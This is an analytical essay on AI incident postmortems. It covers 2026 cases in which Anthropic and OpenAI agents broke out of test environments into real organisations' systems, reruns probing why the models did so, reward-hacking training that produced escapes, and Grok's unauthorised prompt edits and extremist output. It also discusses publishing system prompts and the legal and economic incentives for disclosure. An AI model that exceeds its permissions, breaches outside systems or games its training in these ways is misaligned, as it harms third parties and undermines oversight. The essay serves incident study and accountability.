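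The explanation for Opus 4.7's behaviour was different. Its reasoning already described the target as real, and further proof that it was real made almost no difference to its behaviour, but telling it that it lacked permission did. Training it to recognise the real internet would therefore probably have been the wrong fix.

The reruns also cast doubt on the most encouraging part of the July account, the newest model's restraint, which Anthropic had praised. When investigators restarted the model from the moment it had recognised a real company, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs, so the original restraint may have been luck. But when they gave the same model an explicit way to abandon a broken task without penalty, it always did so within four turns of losing its original target. The original test had pushed the model towards trouble by giving it an impossible task and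 no way to abandon it.

### What such a test can establish

Reruns of this kind are counterfactual tests, which estimate what would have happened if one thing had been different. The effect of a factor is the rate of the behaviour with the factor minus the rate without it. For Opus 4.7, the rate was 23% with the notice forbidding access and 69% without it, an effect of −46 percentage points. Because the investigators made the change themselves and kept the rest of the record the same, a difference that large is strong evidence that the notice changed the behaviour.

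Finding no difference is less conclusive. The published percentages for Opus 4.7 are consistent with 48 runs per condition. With that few runs, the true rates behind the reported 69% and 67% could differ by nearly 20 points, and chance could hide the difference.

By the point where the record is cut, it already contains many of the model's own actions, which may push it to carry on. Anthropic tested this by inserting a reminder to stay within the task's scope. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of runs when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. Investigators therefore can't use reruns to estimate how often a model would misbehave from a fresh start. In the longer reruns, a Claude model also invented the replies from outside systems, and these may have been unrealistic.

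A rerun also cannot show where a tendency came from, so investigators have to vary the training to find out. Anthropic trained a model on 80 practice tasks known to allow cheating, and the resulting model broke out of its restrictions in simulated tests. Before this training, the same model did not misbehave to the same degree. The experiment shows that flawed practice tasks can produce such behaviour, but not that they produced it in Mythos 5. When Anthropic searched its actual training records, it found examples of biased reasoning, but these did not increase as training went on, and it found no single root cause.

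The operational error was still a cause. Anthropic believes the break-ins would not have happened if the test environments had been sealed off as intended. They also would not have happened if the models had stopped at the first good evidence that the targets were real and off limits. Both conditions belong in a root cause analysis. Thallam attributes the year's failures to faulty test environments, but that explains only the open connection. Anthropic was wrong, in its July account, to treat the models' conduct as less important. Its September account may also need correcting, because METR had agreed to investigate independently and Anthropic had made only a preliminary assessment of the fourth break-in.

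### An outline for an AI postmortem

A postmortem about a model needs what any outage postmortem has, and enough detail for readers to judge claims about behaviour. It could follow this order:

1. Status: whether the explanation is provisional, and the date and reason for each revision.
2. The system: the exact model version, system prompt, tools and permissions, and whether the usual safeguards were on.
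3. Effects: who was affected and whether the developer has told them, with the share of requests or runs over the whole period as well as at the peak.
4. Timeline: from the change that introduced the fault, including the first outside complaint and any warning that staff missed.
5. Recent changes: everything that shipped at about the same time, including changes that the developer considers innocent.
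6. Causes: the evidence for each, layer by layer, and the explanations that investigators ruled out. Experiments need a baseline, the number of runs and a description of the grading.
7. Missed chances: why tests and monitors failed, what the people who approved the release knew, and which objections they overrode. Job roles are enough, without names.
8. Corrective actions: an owner, a deadline and a measure of success for each, and the cause it addresses.
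9. Gaps: open questions, and what the developer left out and why.

The companies discussed here did worst at stating who was responsible for each repair and when it was due. At Google, every repair in an internal postmortem has an owner, and a public postmortem could at least name the responsible team.

A poor postmortem often proposes remedies that would suit any incident, such as better testing, or reports a peak figure without the total. It may also accept the model's account of why it acted, or blame a contractor entirely. In July, Anthropic avoided blaming its contractor and said it would approach the repairs as if the responsibility were its own.

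Another bad sign is when a company compares its incident with a rival's before finishing the investigation. Anthropic ended its July post by listing four ways its break-ins differed from OpenAI's. It said that it had found the break-ins through its own search, that its models had used an open connection while OpenAI's had exploited an unknown flaw, that the failure was mainly operational, and that its newest model had stopped by itself. Six weeks later, Anthropic had withdrawn the claim about operational failure and found that the model might have stopped by chance.

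## Publishing corrected system prompts

Unlike a model's training, its system prompt is ordinary text that a developer can publish on a web page for anyone to read. Anthropic has published its system prompts routinely since 2024. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, began in May 2025 in response to an incident, and its record since then is the best available test of what publishing prompts achieves.

### What a system prompt controls

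The developer's software puts the system prompt in front of every conversation. If an engineer changes one line of it, every new conversation uses the new version without any retraining. For a popular chatbot, the change can reach millions of conversations within hours. This makes the prompt useful in an emergency, as it was for OpenAI during the ChatGPT flattery episode, but it also makes it easy to do damage by editing the prompt. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* cites two computer scientists who said that a prompt edit is how you would change a chatbot's output very quickly, with no regard for what else it might affect.

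Prompts work well for supplying facts, setting a tone and laying down procedures. OpenAI used one to build ChatGPT's study mode, which guides students instead of giving them answers, as Willison noted in July 2025. But models follow prompts imperfectly, and a prompt can't remove what a model learned in training. When xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages that month, the computer scientist Talia Ringer said a real fix would probably require retraining and called prompt changes and output filters "Band-Aids", according to Value the Markets' *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments*. Filters are usually separate software, so a published prompt doesn't reveal how they work.

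### Three Grok incidents in 2025

VentureBeat reported that in February 2025, an X user known as Wyatt Walls posted screenshots of an instruction telling Grok to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". xAI had not yet started publishing its prompts, but it didn't stop Grok from revealing them. Within about a day, xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin confirmed that the instruction was real. He said that an employee had added it without asking anyone and that xAI had reversed it as soon as users pointed it out.

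Babuschkin also said publicly that the employee came from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet", according to Fortune (2025). This statement is roughly the opposite of a blameless inquiry, and it did not explain why one employee could change Grok's instructions without anyone's approval.

A similar incident began three months later, on 14 May, when Grok started answering questions about baseball salaries and the name of a streaming service with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim with little evidence. X users again noticed first, and CNBC reproduced the replies, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. The replies stopped within hours, and someone deleted many of them. xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day. Late on 15 May, it said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification"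 to the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on the 14th, bypassing the company's review process.

xAI made three promises. It would publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a website where programmers share files along with a history of the changes. It would add checks so that employees couldn't alter a prompt without review. And it would have a team monitoring Grok's answers around the clock.

The statement gave the time of the change but not its wording. VentureBeat pointed out that xAI had not said who made the change or how it got through the approval process. The files xAI published on GitHub contained only the corrected prompt. heise online observed in *Manipulation of the system prompt* that they consisted mostly of technical instructions and did not include the political one.

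Grok also cast doubt on the number of Jews murdered in the Holocaust, and The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI had not clarified whether the 14 May change was responsible. xAI later blamed that change, but it had described the change as directing Grok to give a specific response on one political topic, so it is not obvious why answers about the Holocaust would be affected. With the missing line, outsiders could have tested whether it caused those answers.

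The third incident was the worst. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated code that fed instructions to the Grok bot on X, which brought outdated instructions back into use. For 16 hours, Grok was prone to echoing extremist posts by X users. It posted antisemitic comments and called itself "MechaHitler". Users drew attention to the problem, and on 8 July xAI said it was removing "inappropriate" posts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025). The next day, Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". xAI published its full explanation on 12 July. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* summarises the company's timeline, which was more detailed than anything it had provided in February or May. This time xAI also quoted some of the faulty wording.

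Two days before xAI published the quotation, Willison had searched the GitHub files for the cause and settled on a line encouraging "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. xAI instead blamed other text, including a statement that Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison reported in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that this text appeared nowhere in the history of the published prompts. Both lines may have contributed, but even a careful reader of the published prompts could not have found the one xAI blamed.

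xAI did not explain why the old instructions were still in its code, or why a bot that it had promised to monitor around the clock misbehaved for 16 hours. It also said that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model", in the apology reproduced by KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). That is hard to accept in full. The programmer Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, argued that a small prompt change can't push other companies' models into Nazism, so xAI's approach to safety in the model itself must have been looser.

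xAI handled a smaller problem much better the same week. Its new model, Grok 4, sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering a controversial question. Asked for its surname, it searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme. By 15 July, xAI had described both faults and published the lines that it had added to correct them, as Willison (2025) recorded. One of them began "Responses must stem from your independent analysis" and ruled out relying on the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI. Another told Grok not to search the web for its own identity, and xAI later added the words "even when asked". A reader could infer from this addition that the first correction hadn't fully worked, which companies seldom announce.

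### Whether xAI kept the repository current

Willison wrote in July 2025 that xAI was updating the repository by hand and that this was "clearly not adequate". He suggested updating the files automatically whenever xAI deployed a new prompt. Some of Grok's instructions became public by accident. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reported that Grok's website was exposing the prompts for its alternative characters, one of which xAI had instructed to convince users of conspiracy theories.

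The repository was more useful in January 2026, when people were using Grok to produce sexualised images of women and children on a huge scale. X declined to comment to Ars Technica, but the site's reporter, Belanger, could read Grok's safety instructions on GitHub. In *Grok assumes users seeking images of underage girls have “good intent”*, she reported that xAI had last updated them two months earlier. The instructions prohibited sexual material involving children, but also directed Grok to "assume good intent" and stated that words like "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean that someone was underage. Belanger could therefore identify a dubious policy without the company's help, although she couldn't confirm that Grok was still using that version.

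On 15 January, xAI announced technical measures to stop Grok's account on X from undressing real people in images. These measures do not seem to be reflected in the company's prompt repository. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that grades AI developers on safety, says the repository was last updated in December 2025. The measures may have involved only filters, or xAI may have changed its prompts without publishing them. The index nevertheless still describes the company as releasing its prompts "regularly", much as the institute did in *System Prompt Transparency* (2025), when that was more accurate.

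Nobody seems to have compared the whole repository with the prompts in use. The nearest thing is Willison's search for the July 2025 wording, which found a mismatch.

In July 2026, xAI again responded to an incident by publishing internal files, this time the source code of its command-line programming tool. Users had discovered that the tool could upload an entire folder to the company's servers, and one reported that it had uploaded their password database and private keys. xAI also disabled the feature, and Musk promised to delete the data. Willison wrote in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source* that he had seen no official explanation of why the tool had uploaded the files.

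### What other developers publish

According to TechYes' *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts*, xAI and Anthropic were among the few major AI companies with public system prompts in May 2025. By April 2026, *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (Willison, 2026) described Anthropic as the only major lab that published them for its chat products, apparently no longer counting xAI.

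Anthropic publishes the prompts for Claude's website and mobile apps, with a page for each model and a date for each version. Willison has built a program that checks these pages daily and summarises any changes. *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics* (Willison, 2026) describes the changes when Claude Fable 5.1 replaced Fable 5. Anthropic added a long section against reproducing lyrics, within days of the news that two music publishers were suing the company. It also removed rules meant to discourage emotional dependence, such as one against inviting users to keep talking. Training may have made those rules unnecessary, or Anthropic may have moved them elsewhere, but comparing the two prompts can't show why they were removed.

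The published prompts are incomplete, so instructions that disappear from them may have been moved elsewhere. For example, Claude has a tool for ending abusive conversations, but Fable 5.1's published prompt no longer mentions it. When Willison asked the model about the tool, it described the rules and attributed them to extra blocks of instructions that Anthropic adds for particular features. A model's account of its own instructions is weak evidence, but Willison had already found in 2025 that the published prompts omitted the descriptions of Claude's tools.

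The Future of Life Institute found no published prompts for the main models of OpenAI, Google, Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. Mistral does publish the prompts for its programming agent, Vibe, and OpenAI's instructions for its programming agent, Codex, are also public. In April 2026 the Codex instructions included an order never to mention goblins, raccoons or pigeons unless they were clearly relevant. Readers could tell that the model had developed an odd habit, but not where it came from. Anthropic publishes the prompts for its main models but withholds those for its agents, Claude Code and Cowork. For control incidents, withholding agent prompts is the more serious gap, because agents are the systems that take actions.

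Regulators may see more than the public does. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, including OpenAI, Google and xAI, agree to include the system prompt in their report on each model.

### The arguments for and against publishing

Publishing a prompt takes little work because the text already exists. Anyone can then check whether the company has removed a particular sentence, whereas OpenAI's promise to improve its tests was hard to check. People can also use the text to hold the company to account. The British MP Jess Asato is suing xAI over sexualised images of her that Grok generated, and the prompt is central to her claim, according to JURIST's *UK lawmaker suing Musk's xAI to stop Grok generating sexualized images* (2026). Her lawyers cite a line allowing "no restrictions on adult sexual content or offensive content". GDN Online reported that the prompt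 also told Grok not to help people who were clearly trying to commit crimes, so the court would have to consider the instructions together. AInauten's *Labour MP suing Elon Musk's xAI* says that the claim draws on publicly posted instructions, and other developers' lawyers have probably noticed that a published prompt can be used against the company in court.

One argument against publishing is that people who know a model's exact rules can look for gaps in them. They can, but secrecy offers limited protection. *System Prompts Leaks*, an online collection, contains what it presents as the full prompts for recent versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. Someone trying to manipulate a model can test whether a leaked prompt helps, whereas a researcher or journalist can't safely rely on a copy that may be wrong. The objection is stronger for details such as how a developer recognises an attack,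 but a developer could remove those passages and mark where they had been.

Marking the gaps would also partly answer the complaint that published prompts are incomplete. An incomplete prompt misleads readers most when they take it for the whole text, as happened when people searched for the cause of Grok's antisemitic posts.

Another objection, which is harder to answer, is that prompts draw attention away from training and filters. A company can change a sentence, publish it and appear to have solved a problem that remains in the model. Alex Georges, whose company sells safeguards for AI products, told Belanger that even an innocent request can produce a harmful image because of what the model learned in training, so developers need separate checks on the output. But a prompt can also point to faults elsewhere. Platformer cites an analysis by Drew Breunig, who found many "hotfixes" in a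 17,000-word Claude prompt. These are short passages added to deal with problems discovered after release, and each suggests that something in the model needed correcting. A published prompt is therefore more useful as an attachment to a postmortem than as a replacement for one.

### What would make a published prompt verifiable

If publication were automatic, as Willison proposed, no one would have to remember to update the files. Each version should include the times it went into and out of use and the products it applied to. The faulty version should stay in the record next to the corrected one.

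Dates on GitHub are not proof, because whoever adds a file can choose its date. Willison deliberately back-dated the entries in his own collection of Claude prompts so that they would match Anthropic's publication dates. A signed record would be stronger, and could work like this:

1. Whenever a prompt goes into use, the developer's software computes a hash, a short code that changes if even one character of the text changes.
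2. The developer signs the hash and the time digitally and adds them to a public log, which outsiders copy.
3. If the developer later alters the text, its hash no longer matches the log.

This works even for text that the developer wants to keep confidential, because nobody can practically reconstruct a long prompt from its hash. With such a log, xAI could have withheld the faulty line in May 2025 and later shown it to an investigator, who could have checked that it was the original. However, the log would prove only that the text had not changed since the developer recorded it. The developer could still have given the model a different prompt.

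To rule that out, an outsider needs access to the live system. An auditor could pick conversations at random, extract all the instructions the model received before the user's first message, and compare them with the log. The log would also have to include the feature-specific blocks and the parts that vary, such as the current date, which Anthropic's software inserts into Claude's prompt each time.

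Asking a model for its prompt is not an adequate substitute for publishing it. In July 2025, a user reported that Grok 4 Heavy, the most expensive version of Grok, refused to reveal its instructions. Willison first took this for a deliberate restriction, then learned that it might be a display fault. When another user got a prompt from the model, he realised it might have found the ordinary Grok 4 prompt through a search. He concluded that it was impossible to tell whether it had.

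## Weighing what a developer gains and risks by publishing

xAI published Grok's instructions to win back trust, and lawyers for a British MP are now using them against the company. A postmortem can give an opponent far more, because it explains what failed, when the company noticed and which safeguards were missing. In the United States, publishing is also mostly a choice. Mills reported in September 2026 that the federal government's new AI framework had no process for companies to tell the public about incidents that happen before a model's release.

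### What a developer gains

A company that publishes first strongly influences how others describe the incident. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* closely followed Anthropic's post about the July break-ins, including the point that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour. Axios later corrected the story to say that a misunderstanding had left the test environment connected to the internet and that, according to Anthropic, the models had not "escaped". Google lacked this advantage in September, when its statement was a reply to a story in The Wall Street Journal.

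A developer's first explanation of an incident can also keep circulating after the developer has withdrawn it. Anthropic has withdrawn its July claim about what its models believed. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* covers the company's later and much larger search, but still describes a model that believed information from a misconfigured environment. The repetition is convenient for Anthropic and gives everyone else a reason to treat early explanations as provisional.

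The evidence that candour earns trust is thinner. Customers' lawyers read these accounts. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler told its clients in *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* that the OpenAI and Anthropic disclosures offered "a helpful comparison", though not proof of an industry pattern. That doesn't mean anyone chose a supplier for its openness. The research on data breaches found that customers hardly react to bad news, and they may react just as little to a company's honesty about it.

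A published account seems to earn a developer little credit with an investigator who has asked for the records behind it. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026 and accused it of obstructing his investigations. In the complaint, quoted by Johnson (2026) in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, he alleged that the company had answered subpoenas with little more than public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. These allegations give only California's side.

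Help from outside experts is a more tangible gain. The victim of an incident often has evidence that the developer lacks. When OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment in July and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, Hugging Face detected and stopped them and began reconstructing what they had done. Buie-Moltz writes in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* that the two companies then investigated together. Anthropic worked with Irregular, its testing partner, and began arranging for METR to see all of its transcripts. A company can get much of this help under a confidentiality agreement, but publishing also brings in experts it would never have thought to ask.

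### The July 2026 chain of disclosures

OpenAI's disclosure most clearly benefited its competitors and the companies that those competitors' models had broken into. Anthropic has given exact dates for its own part, and *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) covers what happened next.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face |
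| 23 July | Anthropic began searching its records and stopped all its cybersecurity tests |
| 24 July | Anthropic had identified three incidents |
| 27 July | Anthropic told Irregular and contacted the three organisations |
| 30 July | Anthropic published its account and urged other developers to search too |
| By 7 August | Meta confirmed an incident in a test run by Irregular, and OpenAI acknowledged one as well |
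| 18 September | Google acknowledged break-ins during a test that Irregular had run in May |

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, which involved six of the runs. It needed only two days to find them. The earliest dated from April, so the evidence had been available for months, but nobody had looked for it. Two of the three organisations had noticed nothing, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it published. The most serious intrusion had reached several hundred rows of real data, and the victim could not respond until somebody told it.

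OpenAI's disclosure reminded Anthropic to check, and because it described the type of incident, Anthropic probably also knew to look for models that had reached the internet from a closed test. A vaguer notice about "a security event during research" would not have suggested that search.

The chain also exposed a fault that no single developer could have known was shared. Irregular's spokesperson told Martin that the Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta cases in its tests were "the exact same evaluation-environment issue". The three competitors had this problem because they all used Irregular as a supplier. Irregular said it was writing a paper on how to run such tests safely, and The Next Web reported that Anthropic now makes outside partners meet certain requirements before they test unreleased models without safeguards.

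Martin also asked Irregular whether any other clients had been affected. The spokesperson said the investigation was continuing and the company could not "go into further details". The spokesperson also said there were "no current open issues", but declined to explain whether that meant misconfigured tests or undisclosed incidents. Irregular may have owed its clients confidentiality, but anyone who took the refusal as a bad sign was right, as Google's admission six weeks later showed.

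Most of this learning benefits organisations other than the one that discloses. OpenAI bore the burden of going first, while Anthropic, Meta and the affected organisations got much of the benefit. Anthropic even compared its own incidents favourably with OpenAI's. OpenAI may have benefited too if the attention on Irregular helped bring OpenAI's own case there to light, but a company can't count on that. Developers acting in their own interest will therefore publish less than would be best for everyone, even if none of them has anything shameful to hide.

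### Lawsuits, investigations and hostile coverage

On 29 September 2026 the nonprofit law group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in a California court over the Hugging Face break-in. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, reports that LASST relies on the state's unfair competition law and its laws on fraud and access to computer data. LASST wants an injunction against further unauthorised access and hopes this will lead developers to change how they build and test agents. OpenAI calls the suit meritless, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*.

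LASST alleges that OpenAI's staff caused the break-in "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports a further claim, that the company already knew hundreds of its agents were out of control. The case may therefore depend on what the company knew and when, and a good postmortem includes a timeline of exactly that. A California law signed in 2025 stops defendants from escaping liability by arguing that an AI system acted on its own, so writing that nobody told the agent to do it won't help a developer.

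The attorney general's suit alleges that OpenAI's agents escaped containment more than 80 times, according to Katz (2026) in *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. It also accuses the company of withholding details of "the full universe of incidents known to the company". OpenAI therefore faces legal risk both for the incidents themselves and for allegedly withholding details about them.

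Neither suit shows that a company gets sued for voluntarily disclosing an incident nobody else had noticed. Hugging Face had caught the intrusion itself, so staying silent would have done little to protect OpenAI. Anthropic's July disclosure is a better test because the victims hadn't noticed. In August, Martin asked the developers and Irregular whether any affected organisation was considering legal action, but none answered.

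Companies take the risk seriously. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned in a securities filing that liability for what autonomous AI does is an open legal question. Once a company sells shares to the public, investors can also sue it over misleading statements. A confident first explanation that the company later withdraws could then lead to a lawsuit as well as embarrassment.

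In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) says companies have not shared incidents mainly because they fear lawsuits. He founded the AI Incident Database expecting companies and governments to contribute their own cases, but after eight years they mostly have not. He notes that a written record of harm gives plaintiffs the evidence they need, and that courts are becoming more willing to treat software as a defective product. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about two thousand similar suits pending. Companies still collect much of the same information through user complaints and bug reports, without calling anything an incident.

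Regulators also read the disclosures. In December, the European Commission was reportedly planning to investigate Anthropic and OpenAI, which had both published accounts of their agents' break-ins. OpenAI's case was the most notorious of the year, so an investigator would probably have started there whatever the company had published. Even so, a cautious lawyer at another developer might conclude that saying less is safer.

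Hostile coverage was the most certain harm to the developer and perhaps the smallest. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) used the word "hacked" in its headline, although the company had carefully explained that the test was misconfigured. Publishing late also draws criticism. Constantin (2026), in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*, complained that developers had often disclosed break-ins weeks or months late, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them.

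The remaining risks come from the details a report discloses. A published transcript may help attackers, and the harm may fall on someone other than the publisher. In Anthropic's incidents, the models had used weaknesses in the victims' systems, so a full account would have exposed companies that had no say in whether to publish. Publishing a trade secret also can't be reversed, and the US Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that a company loses its property right in a trade secret by disclosing it publicly. A list of dates and affected parties rarely contains trade secrets, but an explanation of why a model misbehaved may well contain them, since it can require details of the training data, the rewards and their weights.

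### When an investigation report is privileged

American companies often ask their lawyers to direct an investigation, hoping to keep its findings out of court. Two protections may apply. Attorney–client privilege covers confidential communications between a company and its lawyers made for legal advice. The work-product doctrine covers documents prepared because of an expected lawsuit. Neither protects the underlying facts, as the Supreme Court explained in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). For example, an engineer can decline to reveal what she told the company's lawyer about a test, but she can't use that conversation as a reason to withhold what she saw during the test.

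One data breach case shows how a court decides whether a company must hand over an incident report. In 2019 a hacker took the personal data of about 100 million Americans from the bank Capital One. The bank already had a contract with the security firm Mandiant to investigate such events. After the theft, its outside lawyers signed a new agreement with Mandiant for essentially the same work. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered Capital One to hand over Mandiant's report. The court found that Mandiant would have written much the same report even if nobody had expected a lawsuit. The bank had also shared the report with about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountants.

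The law firm Clark Hill lost a similar argument in 2021. It said it had run one investigation for business purposes and another for its lawyers, but a court in Washington found little evidence that the business investigation had produced its own findings. Clark Hill had also given the lawyers' report to its IT staff and the FBI, so the court ordered the firm to release it. The retailer Target had kept most of its documents private in 2015 because it really had run two investigations. In 2017 the credit agency Experian kept a Mandiant report private, partly because it had not given the full text to its own incident response team.

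A report is more likely to stay secret if the engineers who could use it never see it, which is bad for safety. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) drew on more than 60 interviews and found that lawyers often discourage investigators from writing down their findings or recommending repairs. McGregor advises companies to have in-house lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability. That could at least get repairs made, but engineers who receive a requirement without an account of the incident may not recognise the same fault elsewhere.

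An ordinary postmortem is unlikely to be protected from disclosure in a lawsuit, because engineers write it to repair a service and the company would want it even if lawsuits did not exist. The logs and transcripts behind it are business records, and the company must preserve them once it reasonably expects a lawsuit. A company that publishes a privileged report waives the privilege for whatever it publishes. Giving the report to a government agency usually waives the privilege against private plaintiffs too, because most federal appeals courts, including the one that covers California, have refused to recognise a waiver limited to the government.

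European rules may give less protection still. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Akzo Nobel* (2010) that communications with in-house lawyers are not privileged in the European Commission's competition investigations. It is unclear whether the same rule would apply to investigations under the AI Act. If it did, a developer that relied on in-house lawyers, as McGregor suggests, could not claim privilege for its communications with them in those investigations.

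### When silence is bad news

Economists have a well-known argument that companies will disclose bad news even when no law requires it. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, showed why buyers should expect the worst of a seller who stays silent.

Suppose five developers have searched their records and found 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 serious incidents. Each can prove its number, and customers know that all five have searched. If everyone stays silent, customers will assume each developer had the average number, which is 2. The developers with 0 and 1 will publish because doing so makes them look better. The average among the silent developers then rises to 3, so the developer with 2 publishes as well. That raises the average to 3.5, so the developer with 3 publishes too. Only the developer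 with 4 is still silent, and customers can infer its number.

*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) showed that companies can keep bad news private when outsiders can't tell whether they have anything to disclose. A silent developer may have found four incidents, or it may never have looked. Customers who assume the worst about every silent developer are unfair to those that don't know of any incidents, so developers with bad records can stay silent and pass as ones that don't know.

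A simple version shows how much concealment this allows. Let each developer's record be a number spread evenly between 0 (worst) and 1 (best), and let *h* be the chance that a developer knows its own record. A developer that knows it will publish if the number is above some threshold *t*. Customers judge a silent developer by the average record in the silent group, which contains developers that don't know (average ½) and developers that do know and fall below *t* (average *t*/2). A developer exactly at the threshold gains nothing either way, so:

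*t* = [(1 − *h*) × ½ + *h* × *t* × *t*/2] ÷ [(1 − *h*) + *h* × *t*]

| Chance that a developer knows its record (*h*) | Share of informed developers that stay silent (*t*) |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 41% |
| 0.90 | 24% |
| 0.99 | 9% |

Even when customers are 90% sure that a developer knows its record, nearly a quarter of informed developers can profitably keep quiet, and these are the ones with the worst records.

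Before 21 July 2026, outsiders had little reason to think that any developer had searched its old tests, so they could infer almost nothing from a developer's silence about incidents. Anthropic changed that in its own case by publishing a post that stated how many runs it had searched and what it had looked for. Outsiders could also infer more from the silence of Irregular's other clients, because the post made it clear that they had a reason to check. If a developer published the size and date of every search, including those that found nothing, outsiders could infer something from its silence too, and they could infer more if an outside auditor confirmed the searches.

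### A model of the decision

Grossman and Milgrom also assumed that publishing costs nothing, which is plainly untrue of a company facing lawsuits. A rough model can include the costs. A developer that knows of an incident and cares only about its own interests will disclose it if:

S − B < q(C + P)

Suppose a developer that discloses an incident suffers a loss S, such as from lawsuits and bad publicity, and gains a benefit B, such as more sympathetic customers and officials. If the developer conceals the incident, it may come out anyway, with probability q. The developer then suffers the ordinary loss C plus an extra penalty P for the concealment. The developer expects to lose less by disclosing when q is greater than (S − B)/(C + P).

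Suppose, using invented numbers, that S and C are both 100, B is 20 and P is 150. The threshold is then (100 − 20) ÷ (100 + 150) = 0.32. A developer should therefore disclose if it thinks its chance of being found out is one in three, but keep quiet if it thinks the chance is one in four. The table shows the effect of changing one number at a time.

| Change | Threshold for q |
|---|---|
| None | 0.32 |
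| A safe harbour halves S to 50 | 0.12 |
| A weaker safe harbour cuts S to 80 | 0.24 |
| The penalty for concealment doubles to 300 | 0.20 |
| Disclosure brings no benefit | 0.40 |

OpenAI's decision to publish in July was easy because Hugging Face had found the intrusion, so q was close to 1. Anthropic's was harder because none of the victims it had reached knew of the break-ins, and its testing partner had not noticed them either. On these numbers, a self-interested company might well have stayed silent. But q can rise, since journalists were already looking for similar cases after OpenAI's announcement, and each employee, contractor or evaluator who learns of an incident makes a leak more likely.

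P is probably the most doubtful number. California's fine for breaking its reporting law is trivial for a company of this size, so most of P has to come from judges, customers and the press.

The model applies to a company that knows about the incident. Suppose the company has not looked, and nobody will punish it for failing to notice. If q is 0.4, its expected loss from remaining ignorant is 0.4 × 100 = 40. If it finds the incident, it loses 80 by disclosing it and can expect to lose 0.4 × 250 = 100 by concealing it. Disclosure is therefore the better choice once the company knows, but it would have expected to lose less by not looking. The safe harbour that halves S reduces the loss from disclosure to 30, which makes looking worthwhile. A penalty for careless monitoring could have the same effect.

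A developer's own gains and risks from publishing don't include the harm to victims or the value of the lesson to other developers. Both are reasons to want more disclosure than a company would choose for itself, so governments may reasonably try to change those gains and risks.

### Safe harbours and the negligence objection

The White House has begun trying to lower S, but accounts differ on whom its November 2026 advice to agencies was meant for. Emergent named AI companies. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting as 2015 Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2026), which follows Reuters, described a discussion about operators in banking, energy and emergency services, and stressed that the discussion had produced no rule or new legal protection.

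An administration memo dated 7 December tells agencies to spend the next 12 months encouraging voluntary reports, including reports of incidents that no law requires companies to disclose, according to *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months to boost cyber threat* (Stan, 2026). Agencies are expected to review their rules and propose ways to reduce the liability that such reports can bring, though companies must still fix the weaknesses they report. The 12 months therefore appear to be time for agencies to do this work, not a period in which companies are already protected. A developer that reports before an agency has changed its rules is relying on a stated intention to reduce liability.

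The plan also can't protect developers from the lawsuits that worry them most. A federal agency can promise not to bring its own case, but it can't give up claims that belong to a state or a victim. LASST is a private group suing under Californian law, and the other suit came from California's attorney general, so no federal agency's promise would have stopped either. The weaker safe harbour in the table, which lowers the threshold only from 0.32 to 0.24, probably better reflects what the memo could achieve.

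The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 offers some protection for now. It lets companies share signs of a cyber threat, and ways to defend against it, with the government and with one another. It shields them from liability for sharing the information, but not for the break-in the information describes. Shared information also keeps any legal privilege it had. Congress has already let the Act lapse and revived it, and EconoTimes gives its current expiry date as 11 December 2026.

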